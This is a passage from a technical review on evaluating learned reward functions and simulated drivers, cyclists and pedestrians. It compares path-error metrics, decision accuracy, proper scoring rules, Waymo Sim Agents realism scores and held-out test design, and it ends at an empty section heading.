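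Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used the same German recordings but included drivers who stayed in their lane. The task was to predict whether a driver with a tight gap alongside would cut in within three seconds. Song learned reward functions for both drivers and kept about 30 per cent of the data for testing. The most accurate version was right in 76.4 per cent of cases, but drivers stayed in their lane in about 78.5 per cent, so always predicting "stay" would have been slightly more accurate. That version also correctly predicted only 24 per cent of the cut-ins. Another version, which took account of how the situation had developed over the previous half-second, correctly predicted 49 per cent of them, but its overall accuracy was 72.1 per cent.

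Song's 76.4 per cent therefore doesn't show that these rewards are better than the ones that reproduced 40.2 per cent of lane changes. Song also calculated each prediction from recorded positions and did not simulate the drive that followed, so an agent could not crash.

### The model with the smallest error

Siebinga and colleagues did not report path errors, so we can't tell from their study how close the crashing agents stayed to the recorded paths. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured both path error and behaviour for three prediction models, using recordings from US Highway 101 and Interstate 80. None of the models has a reward function learned by IRL, so the results are evidence about the measures, not about learned rewards.

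CSP-LSTM is a neural network that learns from the past movements of a vehicle and its neighbours. IPBT combines a set of candidate paths, then revises its predictions if vehicles would collide. BIP-KM infers where a driver is heading and predicts each vehicle without considering the others. Each model received three seconds of driving and predicted the next five. The table shows the root mean square error in metres.

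| Time ahead | CSP-LSTM | IPBT | BIP-KM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.57 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| 3 seconds | 2.10 | 2.98 | 2.81 |
| 5 seconds | 4.49 | 5.62 | 6.21 |

CSP-LSTM had the smallest error throughout. Srinivasan and colleagues then checked whether each model reproduced several patterns in how people drive.

The first pattern is who goes first when a car joins the highway. For each pair of vehicles, the researchers divided each vehicle's distance to the merging point by its current speed to estimate when it would arrive. If the car on the highway is 100 metres away at 25 metres per second, and the joining car is 60 metres away at 20 metres per second, they will arrive in 4 and 3 seconds, so the joining car has a lead of 1 second. In the recordings, a vehicle with a clear lead went first. All three models reproduced the relationship between lead and order almost perfectly, with an R²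 above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match.

This result is weak evidence about interaction, because BIP-KM ignores other vehicles and still matched the human pattern. A car with a clear lead will normally arrive first even if neither driver reacts to the other. Decision accuracy, like path distance, can look good because most test cases are easy. Encounters in which both vehicles would arrive at about the same time are a better test of interaction.

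#### Missed lane changes

The second pattern was the courtesy lane change, in which a driver on the highway moves over to make room for a joining car. Srinivasan and colleagues could not observe the drivers' motives, so they counted all lane changes by highway drivers shortly before a merge. They then compared how often these happened when there was a conflict, meaning that the two vehicles would have arrived within a second of each other, and when there was not. When the count began five seconds before the merge, drivers on Highway 101 changed lane significantly more often if there was a conflict (p = 0.0367). None of the models showed a significant difference.

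The evidence for this human pattern is weak, however. The researchers tested five time windows on each of two highways, and only one of the ten comparisons was significant. A standard correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that Interstate 80 was too congested for drivers to move over. That is plausible, but the data don't establish that people made courtesy lane changes on either road. Because the pattern may be due to chance, a model's failure to reproduce it is weak evidence against the model.

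The total number of lane changes before merges is better evidence that path error can be misleading. CSP-LSTM had the smallest path error, but it predicted very few of these lane changes, and always fewer than the other two models. One possible reason is that wrongly predicting a lane change puts the path off by a full lane width, so when lane changes are hard to predict, a model can reduce its average error by predicting that every driver stays in lane.

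For lane changes away from merges, however, CSP-LSTM was one of the two better models on each highway. The ranking by path error was therefore sometimes a reasonable guide to behaviour, but it was impossible to tell from the errors alone when this was the case.

#### Near-collisions

Srinivasan and colleagues also drew a box around every vehicle, with a 0.3-metre margin on each side, and counted how often another vehicle entered it. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of interactions, but generally more often in the models' predictions than in the recordings. CSP-LSTM did particularly badly near merges on the congested Interstate 80. BIP-KM was about as safe as IPBT in most of the merging comparisons, even though only IPBT checks for collisions.

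Some of the extra near-collisions may come from the test, because the other vehicles were replayed and could not react. But this affects all three models, so it doesn't explain why the one with the smallest path error did so badly on Interstate 80.

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the question of how low an average error needs to be is "fundamentally ill-posed". The same 4.49-metre error could come from a car that is one length behind on an empty road or from one that has failed to change lane.

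### When the two measures rank models differently

The highway studies either replayed neighbouring vehicles from recordings or ran no free simulation at all. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) simulated both sides of an encounter. It used 34 recorded meetings between a pedestrian and a vehicle at a crossing without traffic lights, and trained agents on a hand-written reward function. Different versions of the model gave the agents different human limitations. One made their vision imprecise, and another limited how they could move, for example by penalising pedestrians for changing speed.

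| Version | Average displacement error | Final displacement error | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited vision | 4.60 m | 11.36 m | Pedestrian always first, vehicle never yields |
| Limited movement | 5.61 m | 9.41 m | Vehicle sometimes first, sometimes yields |
| Both limits | 2.87 m | 5.41 m | Vehicle sometimes first, sometimes yields |

The model with limited vision has a lower average error than the model with limited movement, although its pedestrians always go first. They can hurry across without penalty, so they have little reason to wait. The model with limited movement has the lower final error, so which version looks better depends on the choice between these two common distance measures.

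The version with both limits had the smallest error on both distance measures, and in this case the smaller error did go with more realistic behaviour. But when the real vehicle had gone first, even this version usually had the pedestrian cross first. Wang and colleagues did not report the share of encounters in which the simulated order matched the real one, which would have shown how often this version got the main decision wrong.

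*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) found a similar disagreement between four neural networks that predict traffic at German roundabouts. A driver entering a roundabout can go ahead of a car already on it or yield. The researchers scored this decision by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model rates "go" as more likely in a randomly chosen case where the driver went than in one where the driver yielded. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The distances are the average errors of the best of six predicted paths.

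| Model | Path error | AUC for going or yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 0.974 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 0.986 |
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 0.990 |
| FJMP | 2.02 m | 0.990 |

The model with the smallest path error was the worst at predicting decisions, and the model with the largest path error tied for best. Schumann and colleagues suggest that FJMP does well on decisions because it predicts all vehicles together. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other three models also rank in opposite orders on path error and decision accuracy.

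However, all four models predict the decision very well, and their AUCs differ little. Schumann and colleagues found on another dataset that a model's errors can vary a lot between training runs, so repeating the experiment might change the models' ranking. When they trained the models on a larger American dataset before adapting them to the roundabouts, Wayformer still had the smallest path error, at 1.27 metres, but its AUC rose to 0.988, almost level with FJMP's 0.990. The disagreement between path error and AUC evidently depends on training as well as on the type of model.

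### Measuring distance within the right manoeuvre

The two measures sometimes agree. *MDG* (2025), which presents a model for simulating traffic, reports that adding one component reduced the error of its best path from 1.41 to 1.31 metres and raised a realism score covering movement, interaction and position on the road from 0.768 to 0.784. *LMR* (Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues, 2023) replaced straight-line distance with distance along the lanes, so that an error into the wrong lane counts differently from one along the right lane. Three prediction models ranked in the same order under both distances. This is only mild support for straight-line distance, because two unrelated measures would agree on the order of three models one time in six.

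In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested prediction models in 9,059 recorded scenarios and found that a model's average error was only weakly related to how well an automated vehicle drove using its predictions. They suggest that simple error measures such as distance are often sufficient in less complex settings where vehicles interact little, like highways. But the crashes in the German simulations and the missed lane changes on the American roads both occurred on highways. How much the drivers have to respond to each other seems to matter more than the type of road.

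Path distance is easiest to defend when it is reported alongside a collision count, as in some recent work. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) treats distance as a measure of similarity to a human driver and reports collisions and departures from the road separately. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives the distance and the collision rate at every half-second up to six seconds, so readers can see whether drifting off the path and crashing occur at the same time.

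Researchers can also calculate the distance separately for each manoeuvre. *A Framework for Probabilistic Generic Traffic Scene Prediction* (2018) did this and found sideways errors of no more than 0.5 metres for every manoeuvre after four seconds. It gave the model the correct manoeuvre in advance, so the result shows how well the model carries out a decision, not how well it predicts one. Siebinga and colleagues allow researchers to compare individual paths in their second stage, as long as they keep the manoeuvres separate.

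On the German data, this combination would have revealed most of the failures. Counting collisions would have revealed the 875 crashes, and counting road departures would have revealed the other 493 serious errors. The 593 agents that stayed in their lane would have counted as wrong decisions. Researchers could then have measured path distance for the remaining 1,318 agents without mixing missed lane changes with slightly early ones.

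Distance would still have been a poor way to detect the small safety margins. The average speed was 29.7 metres per second, so a time gap that is 0.2 seconds too short puts the car about 6 metres too close to the one in front. A car 6 metres too far back would have the same path error. *A Novel Deep Neural Network for Trajectory Prediction in Automated Vehicles* (2023) separates errors along the road from errors across it. This would show that the error was along the road, but because the errors are squared, it wouldn't show whether the car was too close or too far back. Position also shows closing speed only indirectly. If two cars are both 20 metres behind a truck, the distance between them is zero at that moment, even if one is closing at 3.8 metres per second and would hit the truck in 5.3 seconds, while the other is closing at 9.4 metres per second and would hit it in 2.1 seconds.

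The American near-collisions would also be easy to miss. A car that passes 20 centimetres from another wouldn't appear in a collision count, and its path error could be small. To detect them, researchers would have to report the smallest gap or the shortest time to collision as well.

Measuring distance only within correct manoeuvres can also make a better model look worse. Suppose two models simulate the same 100 encounters. The first makes the right decision in 40 easy ones, with an average error of 1 metre. The second gets the same 40 right with the same error, and also gets 50 harder ones right with an average error of 2.8 metres. The second model's average error over all 90 is 2 metres, twice the first's. Comparing errors only on the 40 encounters both models got right would show that they are equally accurate there, and comparing their shares of correct decisions would show that the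 second is better, with 90 per cent against 40.

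## What can one recorded outcome show?

A model that makes the same decision as the driver in only 70 per cent of encounters may be as good as any model can be, because people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Each test encounter happened only once, so the recording shows what the driver did but not what else the driver might have done.

Suppose drivers at a certain crossing yield to pedestrians 70 per cent of the time, and nothing visible beforehand shows which drivers will yield. A perfect model gives yielding a probability of 0.7. If the simulation samples from that probability, the simulated driver matches the recorded one when both yield or neither does, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of encounters. A model in which drivers always yield matches the recording in 70 per cent of encounters, and no model can do better on average, even though this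 one never simulates a driver who fails to yield.

Both models can have the same reward function. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 who yields 70 per cent of the time values yielding 0.85 more than going. A simulation with this reward matches the driver's choice 58 per cent of the time if it samples the choice and 70 per cent if it takes the most likely one.

The ceiling also depends on what the model can observe. If seven in ten drivers always yield and the rest never do, a model that could tell them apart would be right every time. One outcome per driver can't distinguish this case from one where every driver yields with a probability of 0.7, but repeated encounters can. With fixed habits, the same driver's choices on two identical occasions will always match, while with a probability of 0.7 they will match 58 per cent of the time. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly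 Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, used repeated drives by 11 drivers because only repeats can separate a driver's own variation from stable differences between drivers.

Chance affects path distance too. Suppose half of all cyclists pass the pedestrian on the left and half on the right, with sideways offsets of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 metres. A simulated cyclist who rides straight at the pedestrian has a mean squared error of (0 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0) / 5 = 0.3 square metres. A perfect model picks a side at random. Half of its rides match the recording exactly. The other half pass on the other side, which doubles every error and gives a mean squared error of 1.2 square metres. The model's average is therefore 0.6 square metres, twice that of the cyclist who rides straight. Both have an average absolute error of 0.4 metres.

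Zhou and colleagues prove the general result. The expected squared error of a simulated path is the sum of three parts:

(distance between the average simulated and average real path)² + spread of the simulated paths + spread of the real paths

For the cyclists, this gives 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for the perfect model and 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 for riding straight on. If researchers can adjust a model's spread without changing its average path, choosing the settings with the smallest error will remove the spread. Averaging the simulated paths before comparing them with the recording doesn't help, because the average of a left and a right swerve is a straight line. The perfect model then scores 0.3, the same as the model that rides straight on and crashes.

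### Scores that allow for several outcomes

One remedy is the best-of-k error, which uses only the simulated path, out of k, that is closest to the recorded one. The perfect model then has an error only if all k paths go to the wrong side. Its expected squared error falls to 0.15 with three paths and 0.02 with six, while a model that rides straight on still has an error of 0.3.

This remedy fails when one outcome is more common than the other. Suppose 90 per cent of cyclists pass on the left. The table shows how often a model should simulate a left pass to minimise its expected best-of-k error.

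| Simulated paths per encounter | Share of left passes with the lowest error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 61% |

Two simulated paths give the right answer only because this example has two possible outcomes. With six paths, a model that passes on the right far too often beats a perfect one. Zhou and colleagues show that which model scores best on this measure generally depends on the number of simulated paths, which is unrelated to how people behave. Thiede and Brahma, in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved that with many paths, the best-scoring model assigns a probability density roughly proportional to the square root of the true one. If people are four times as likely to be at one position as at another, the model gives it only twice the density. They explain that adding a path to an area that already has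 many barely reduces the error, whereas a rare outcome with no path nearby adds a lot to it.

Other measures reward spreading the guesses out even more. Some count a hit if any guess ends within a set distance of the recorded endpoint, such as 2 metres, so a second guess in the same area gains nothing. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, point out that researchers have trained separate models for the two kinds of measure. They instead trained one model to predict probabilities, then chose its six guesses to suit each measure. This gave the best results on every measure of a Waymo prediction benchmark. A best-of-six error therefore depends partly on how researchers pick the six guesses.

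#### Scoring the probabilities

Held-out log-likelihood scores the model's probabilities directly, without turning them into guesses. It is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and higher is better. An alternative is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of yielding and the outcome, which is 1 if the driver yielded and 0 otherwise. A lower Brier score is better. The table shows the expected scores when drivers yield 70 per cent of the time.

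| Model's probability of yielding | Accuracy when sampled | Log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 58% | −0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 66% | −0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 70% | −∞ | 0.30 |

Accuracy is highest for the model that always yields, but log-likelihood and the Brier score are best for the model with the correct probability. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only the true probabilities give the best expected score.

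Log-likelihood becomes infinitely bad if the model assigned zero probability to even one event that occurred. Many simulators also produce paths without calculating their probabilities. *TrajFlow* (2023), a study of pedestrian prediction, argues that likelihood is of limited use when each situation has only one recorded outcome, so it also reports a best-of-20 distance, which is easier to interpret. One outcome reveals little about the probabilities in a single encounter, but log-likelihood averaged over many encounters still favours the correct probabilities, unlike best-of-20 distance.

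The energy score is strictly proper and needs only simulated paths:

energy score = average distance from the simulated paths to the recorded path − ½ × average distance between two simulated paths

A lower score is better. The second term lowers the score of a model whose paths vary, so a model no longer gains by removing that variation. For the cyclists who pass left and right equally often, the root mean square gap is 0.55 metres between a straight path and a swerve, and 1.10 metres between the two swerves. With this gap as the distance, a model that always rides straight on scores 0.55, and so does one that always passes on the left. The perfect model's paths are on average 0.55 metres from the recording and also 0.55 metres from each other, so it scores 0.55 − ½ × 0.55, or about 0.27.

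*MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how wild animals move, uses the energy score as its main measure, partly because it needs only samples. The energy score is less sensitive to how positions at different moments depend on each other, so Zhou and colleagues add a second score that checks this. In their tests on held-out drives, models with settings chosen by energy score predicted the distribution of paths better than the other simulation-based methods did. These models still varied too little and missed lasting disturbances, so a proper score can identify the best available model even when that model is not good.

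#### Comparing whole distributions

The review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) recommends comparing the whole distribution of predictions with the distribution of real outcomes. A few datasets make this possible for individual situations. *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) used one of these, Forking Paths, which contains several futures for each starting situation. A model that predicts only one of these futures has a large error on the others.

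Ordinary recordings have to be pooled across encounters before their distributions can be compared with simulated ones. Mohammed, Sayed and Bigazzi did this for cyclists on a one-way path in Vancouver. They used GAIL to learn a policy from video, then compared the simulated and observed joint distributions of speed, direction and spacing in cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set. The distributions were similar, and the model also performed well against two earlier cyclist simulations. GAIL produces no usable reward function, so this result supports only the policy.

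Comparing the joint distribution of several variables is a stronger test than comparing each variable separately. If real cyclists slow down when others are close and simulated cyclists speed up, the distributions of speeds and gaps could each match perfectly even though the relationship between them is wrong. Even this test covers only the variables that the researcher includes. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) compared models of drivers and of people handing over objects, and found that their rankings changed substantially depending on how the movements were represented.

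### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

In 2023 the self-driving car company Waymo launched a public test of simulated road users. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each scene. They don't need a reward function. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the scoring, which is based on likelihood. The likelihood of a whole scene would be too hard to estimate, so they score features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the road edge.

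For each road user and feature, the values from all 32 simulations go into a histogram. The score is the share of the histogram in the same bin as the recorded value, combined across moments with a geometric mean. The overall realism score is a weighted average over features. Waymo's *Sim Agents* lists ten features for the 2025 version, which added a feature for running red lights.

The histogram combines all moments, so the order of events doesn't matter. Suppose a recorded car drives at 10 metres per second for four seconds and then stands still for four. Thirty-two exact copies would put half the histogram in each of two speed bins, giving a score of 0.5. Simulated cars that stood still first and then drove would also score 0.5. Because moments are combined, even the recorded future scores below 1. It scored 0.722 in 2023, and *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports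 0.833 for the 2025 version. Assuming constant velocity scores 0.399 on that version. SUMO, a conventional rule-based simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

#### Realism and displacement error

Realism and displacement error ranked the 2023 entries differently. The table shows five of the models that Montali and colleagues compared.

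| Model | Realism | Average error of all 32 paths | Error of the closest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTE | 0.645 | 3.86 m | 1.67 m |
| MVTA | 0.636 | 3.93 m | 1.87 m |
| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 2.13 m | 1.68 m |
| Wayformer, 32 identical paths | 0.575 | 2.50 m | 2.50 m |
| CAD | 0.531 | 3.33 m | 2.31 m |

MVTE has the highest realism score, but its average error is about 80 per cent larger than MTR+++'s. Montali and colleagues found that models with a smaller closest-path error tended to have higher realism scores, whereas average error showed no such trend. We'd expect this if the best models vary their behaviour, because average error counts all variation as a mistake. Wayformer's realism score was 11 per cent higher with 32 varied simulations than with 32 copies of its most likely one.

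The scores have since moved closer together. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists eight models with realism scores between 0.7814 and 0.7858. One of them, UniMM, ranks sixth on realism but second on closest-path error. In *RLFTSim*'s (2026) recalculated comparison, the top two scores differ by 0.0006, and the standard error of a single score is about 0.0003 on the validation data. These two scores alone don't establish which model is better, though testing both models on the same scenes can make a small difference detectable. *RLFTSim* also suggests that the scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the measure.

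#### Should a simulated driver copy mistakes?

Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, identifies several such flaws. Collisions and leaving the road make up half the score, and many of those recorded are probably labelling errors. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2 per cent of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road. Cornelisse tested a simulated driver that copied the recordings exactly, except that it never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have put it second to last on the leaderboard. Cornelisse recommends checking safety separately from similarity to human driving.

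*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describes a method that steers simulated road users away from abnormal actions. The method reduced the collision rate of a model called SMART from 5.5 to 4.0 per cent and its average error from 4.00 to 3.44 metres, but the model's realism score fell from 0.763 to 0.719. The paper attributes this fall to the way realism is measured and gives an example. A recorded car slowed down, probably for something outside the recorded scene, and then disappeared from the data. A simulated car that copied it and stopped on an empty road had a realism score of 0.612, while one that kept driving scored 0.510.

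This example is convincing, but the method also made the simulations much less varied. The closest-path error rose from 1.96 to 3.14 metres, and the gap between the average and closest-path errors shrank from about 2 metres to 0.3. Losing realistic variation should lower a likelihood score, and the published figures don't show how much of the score's fall is due to this loss.

Waymo's *Challenges* announced that there would be no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards still accept entries.

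### When the other person is a recording

The Waymo challenge simulates everyone in the scene, but many tests of learned rewards simulate one person and replay the others. According to Montali and colleagues, replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones because they never give way. Suppose a recorded driver kept to 10 metres per second, with another car 8 metres behind at the same speed. If the simulated driver goes at 9 metres per second, the replayed car hits the simulated one after eight seconds. The test counts a crash, though a real driver behind would have slowed down.

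Replay can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the recorded pedestrian stepped to one side because the real cyclist had started to pass on the other. The simulated cyclist rides into the open space, which matches the recording, but the pedestrian's movement had already revealed the real cyclist's choice. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting only choices that the simulated cyclist makes before the replayed pedestrian reacts.

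Reactive partners avoid both problems, but the result then depends on how they react. Montali and colleagues describe road users that follow simple rules as too accommodating. An agent that cuts in dangerously may never crash if everyone else brakes for it.

Small differences can also grow quickly when drivers react to each other. Suppose two cars approach a narrow bridge and would arrive after 4.0 and 4.1 seconds. If the first car loses 0.2 seconds in the simulation, the second crosses first and the first waits 3 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a 2-metre error grows to about 30 metres. This large error comes from a close decision that real drivers might easily have made the other way. One solution is to measure path distance only until the simulated and recorded decisions differ, and to report the decision separately.

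In any rollout, errors also build up even when no decision is close. When Montali and colleagues ran the same Wayformer model at two planning rates, its average error was 2.5 metres when it planned twice a second and 6.8 metres when it planned ten times a second. The model had learned only from recorded situations, and planning more often made it rely more on simulated ones. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents*, the share of simulated road users leaving the road rose to between 1.3 and 1.9 times the recorded rate by the eighth second. A single average over the whole simulation would hide this increase.

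### What "held out" means

A test can withhold moments, encounters, people or sites, and each choice answers a different question.

| What the test withholds | What training and test data may still share | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Moments | Encounters, people and sites | The model can fill gaps in encounters it has seen |
| Encounters | People and sites | The model can predict new encounters between familiar people |
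| People | Sites | The model can predict strangers in a familiar place |
| Sites | Type of road and local customs | The model can predict behaviour in a new place |

Splitting the data by moment is the weakest test. At ten recordings a second, a cyclist riding at 4 metres per second moves only 40 centimetres from one moment to the next, so almost every test moment lies between two nearly identical training moments. The overlapping windows that Huang and colleagues used have a similar problem. Splitting by encounter prevents this, but a model can still learn the habits of people who appear in both the training and test data. Kim and colleagues withheld whole street maps and traffic scenarios, which tests the model in new situations but not on new people.

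Jiang and colleagues divided the German highway data by recording, using the first 40 recordings for one set of driver models and the other 20 for another. This keeps each encounter within one group of recordings, but it separates sites only if all the recordings from each site are in the same group.

The unit matters in the Waymo data because many scenes come from the same segment. The roughly 576,000 scenes are 9.1-second windows cut from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, an average of between five and six per segment, so they must overlap heavily. If windows from one segment were in both training and test data, the model could have been trained on part of what it is tested on. Even if each segment's windows are all in training or all in test data, overlapping test windows are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the standard errors too small.

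Information can also leak through the simulation's settings. In a held-out test, taking a driver's desired speed from the recording, as Siebinga and colleagues did, would reveal something about the future. A destination taken from the recording can reveal even more, because it may show which way a cyclist turned. If researchers choose the features or the discount by comparing test scores, they are using the test data for training, so they need a separate validation set for these choices.

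#### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a model makes the right decision in 34 of 40 held-out encounters, an accuracy of 85 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of encounters, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is about 71 to 93 per cent. If people brake in 75 per cent of such encounters, the test can't rule out that the model is no more accurate than always predicting braking. The researcher would need around 200 encounters to narrow the margin to about 5 percentage points either way.

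These figures assume the encounters are independent. Suppose the 40 encounters involve eight cyclists, with five encounters each, and the model's successes with the same cyclist have a correlation of 0.5. The data then carry as much information as 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, independent encounters, and the interval widens to about 59 to 96 per cent. Recording new cyclists would narrow the interval more than recording the same eight again.

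Comparing two models on the same encounters needs a different calculation, because only the encounters where one is right and the other wrong help show which is better. Suppose the first model gets 34 of the 40 right and the second gets 30. The evidence for the first model is strongest if it got the same 30 right plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. A lead of 10 percentage points over 40 encounters is therefore never statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

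## Is a better score due to the reward or to the planning model?

A statistically significant lead doesn't show that the better-scoring model has the better reward function, because the score also depends on the planning model, the training that produces the policy, and the simulator. Gleave and colleagues point out that when a simulated agent behaves wrongly, its rollouts can't show whether the reward is wrong or the training failed to find a good policy for that reward.

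### Changing the score while the reward stays the same

Suppose a cyclist's reward function subtracts 1 for braking and 10 for hitting a pedestrian. The pedestrian is three seconds away, and the cyclist needs two seconds to stop. An agent that plans one second ahead considers only the penalty for braking until it is too late to stop, while one that plans four seconds ahead brakes in time. If the real cyclist braked, only the second agent makes the right decision, although both have the same reward function.

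The planning model also includes perception, because people act on what they think they see. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) compared a change in the reward with a change in perception, using data from 20 people who pressed a button when they felt safe to cross a virtual road. The simulated pedestrian gained 20 for crossing safely, lost 20 for being hit, and lost a little for any delay. The changed reward also subtracted a penalty, which was larger the sooner the approaching car would arrive. The changed perception made the pedestrian's view of the car's position imprecise. The table shows the average error in the mean crossing time across 14 scenarios.

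| | Exact vision | Imprecise vision |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2.90 s | 1.30 s |
| Reward with a dislike of approaching cars | 0.94 s | 0.34 s |

Adding the new reward term alone or imprecise vision alone removed more than half of the error. The two resulting models fitted the individual crossing times almost equally well, with total log-likelihoods of −594 for the new reward and −588 for imprecise vision. A researcher who assumed exact vision could therefore mistake the effects of poor vision for a strong dislike of approaching cars. The new reward term reduced the error by 1.96 seconds with exact vision but only 0.96 seconds with imprecise vision, so no single number gives the reward's share of the improvement.

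Specific patterns in the behaviour separated the two explanations better than the overall fit did. People were somewhat more willing to cross in front of a fast car than a slow one that would arrive at the same time. Adding imprecise vision to the model was enough to reproduce this, but adding only the new reward term was not. People also tended to cross earlier when a yielding car stopped further away, which the new reward term reproduced on its own and imprecise vision did not. These models were fitted and tested on the same data, so the results help to explain the behaviour but don't validate the reward on new encounters.

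Training details also matter. Adversarial IRL tends to give the policy negative rewards while the discriminator can still distinguish its behaviour from the recordings. Suppose the reward averages −1 per step and a collision simply ends the simulation. Crashing after 10 steps gives a total of −10, while driving safely for 100 steps gives −100, so the agent learns to crash. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a driver model that avoids this by adding 5 to the reward at every step. The totals in the example become 40 and 400, so the agent learns to keep driving. The added constant can determine whether the simulated driver crashes, though it isn't evidence of what drivers want.

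The training algorithm can also affect the score. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends inferring the reward with an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's behaviour, then training new agents with one that reuses earlier experience. It attributes much of the difficulty in reusing learned rewards to choosing these algorithms the other way round.

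Changing how the simulator moves other cars can reverse the ranking of two planning models. nuPlan is a simulator built from recorded driving that scores automated driving out of 100. *CaRL* (2025) reports that a model called Diffusion Planner scored 90 when the surrounding cars replayed their recorded paths and 83 when they followed a car-following formula. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula with a learned model of other drivers. On a set of hard scenarios, this raised Diffusion Planner's score from 68.8 to 75.7 but lowered that of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, from 75.2 to 67.3. The score for repeating the human driver's own path rose from 68.8 to 85.9, so the formula had made the human's driving look worse than it was.

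Choosing the traffic model that best matches the recordings doesn't solve this problem. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), the MTR model had a larger average displacement error than CTG. But when an automated vehicle left its recorded path, MTR's simulated cars collided with it less often.

### One reward with several planning depths

Kim and colleagues varied the planning model while keeping the reward fixed in the street-crossing and highway-overtaking games. Standard adversarial IRL assumes that people plan over the whole future. The new method instead trains four policies for each player on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the rewards over a set number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. The number of steps is 2, 3, 5 or 10 in the crossing game and 12, 16, 20 or 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) in the highway game.

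The researchers then froze the reward and the policies and trained a router, a small neural network that weights each policy depending on the current situation. The router learns from the recorded actions to give more weight to the policies that assigned a high probability to the player's action.

Planning depth alone changed the behaviour considerably. In one training run, simulated highway drivers crashed in 87.4 per cent of rounds with a depth of 12 steps and 76.7 per cent with a depth of 20, compared with 72.4 per cent for the real players.

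The next table compares the models on the held-out street maps and traffic scenarios. The accuracy column shows next-action accuracy. The other columns show the average difference, in percentage points, between each player's recorded rate and the rate in simulated rollouts. "Clearing" the highway means overtaking every car.

| Model | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: actions | Crossing: success | Highway: accuracy | Highway: actions | Highway: clearing |
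|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 6.6 | 28.0 | 0.629 | 3.1 | 12.3 |
| New method, one depth | 0.610 | 3.7 | 19.1 | 0.654 | 3.4 | 13.1 |
| New method, weights fixed for each round | 0.617 | 4.5 | 18.8 | 0.675 | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| New method, weights vary within a round | 0.647 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 0.718 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 2.4 | 19.0 | 0.794 | 2.3 | 14.1 |
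| Time-to-collision rule | 0.485 | 2.8 | 51.4 | 0.794 | 2.1 | 14.6 |

The full method was more accurate than standard adversarial IRL in both games, and its rollouts were more realistic in the crossing game. Pedestrians simulated with standard adversarial IRL waited too little by 15.5 percentage points and got across in about 79 per cent of rounds. With the full method, they waited too little by 4.9 points and got across in about 60 per cent of rounds, closer to the real players' 52 per cent.

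The smaller differences in the success column mean little. Each player had only eight held-out rounds, so even a model with exactly the right success rate would be off by 12.2 points on average. On the highway, players cleared the road in 14.6 per cent of held-out rounds, so a simulated driver that never cleared it would have an error of 14.6 points, only slightly worse than the full method's 11.9. Standard adversarial IRL came slightly closer to the players' crash rates than the full method did, with an error of 16.3 points compared with 17.0.

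#### How much of the gain came from the reward?

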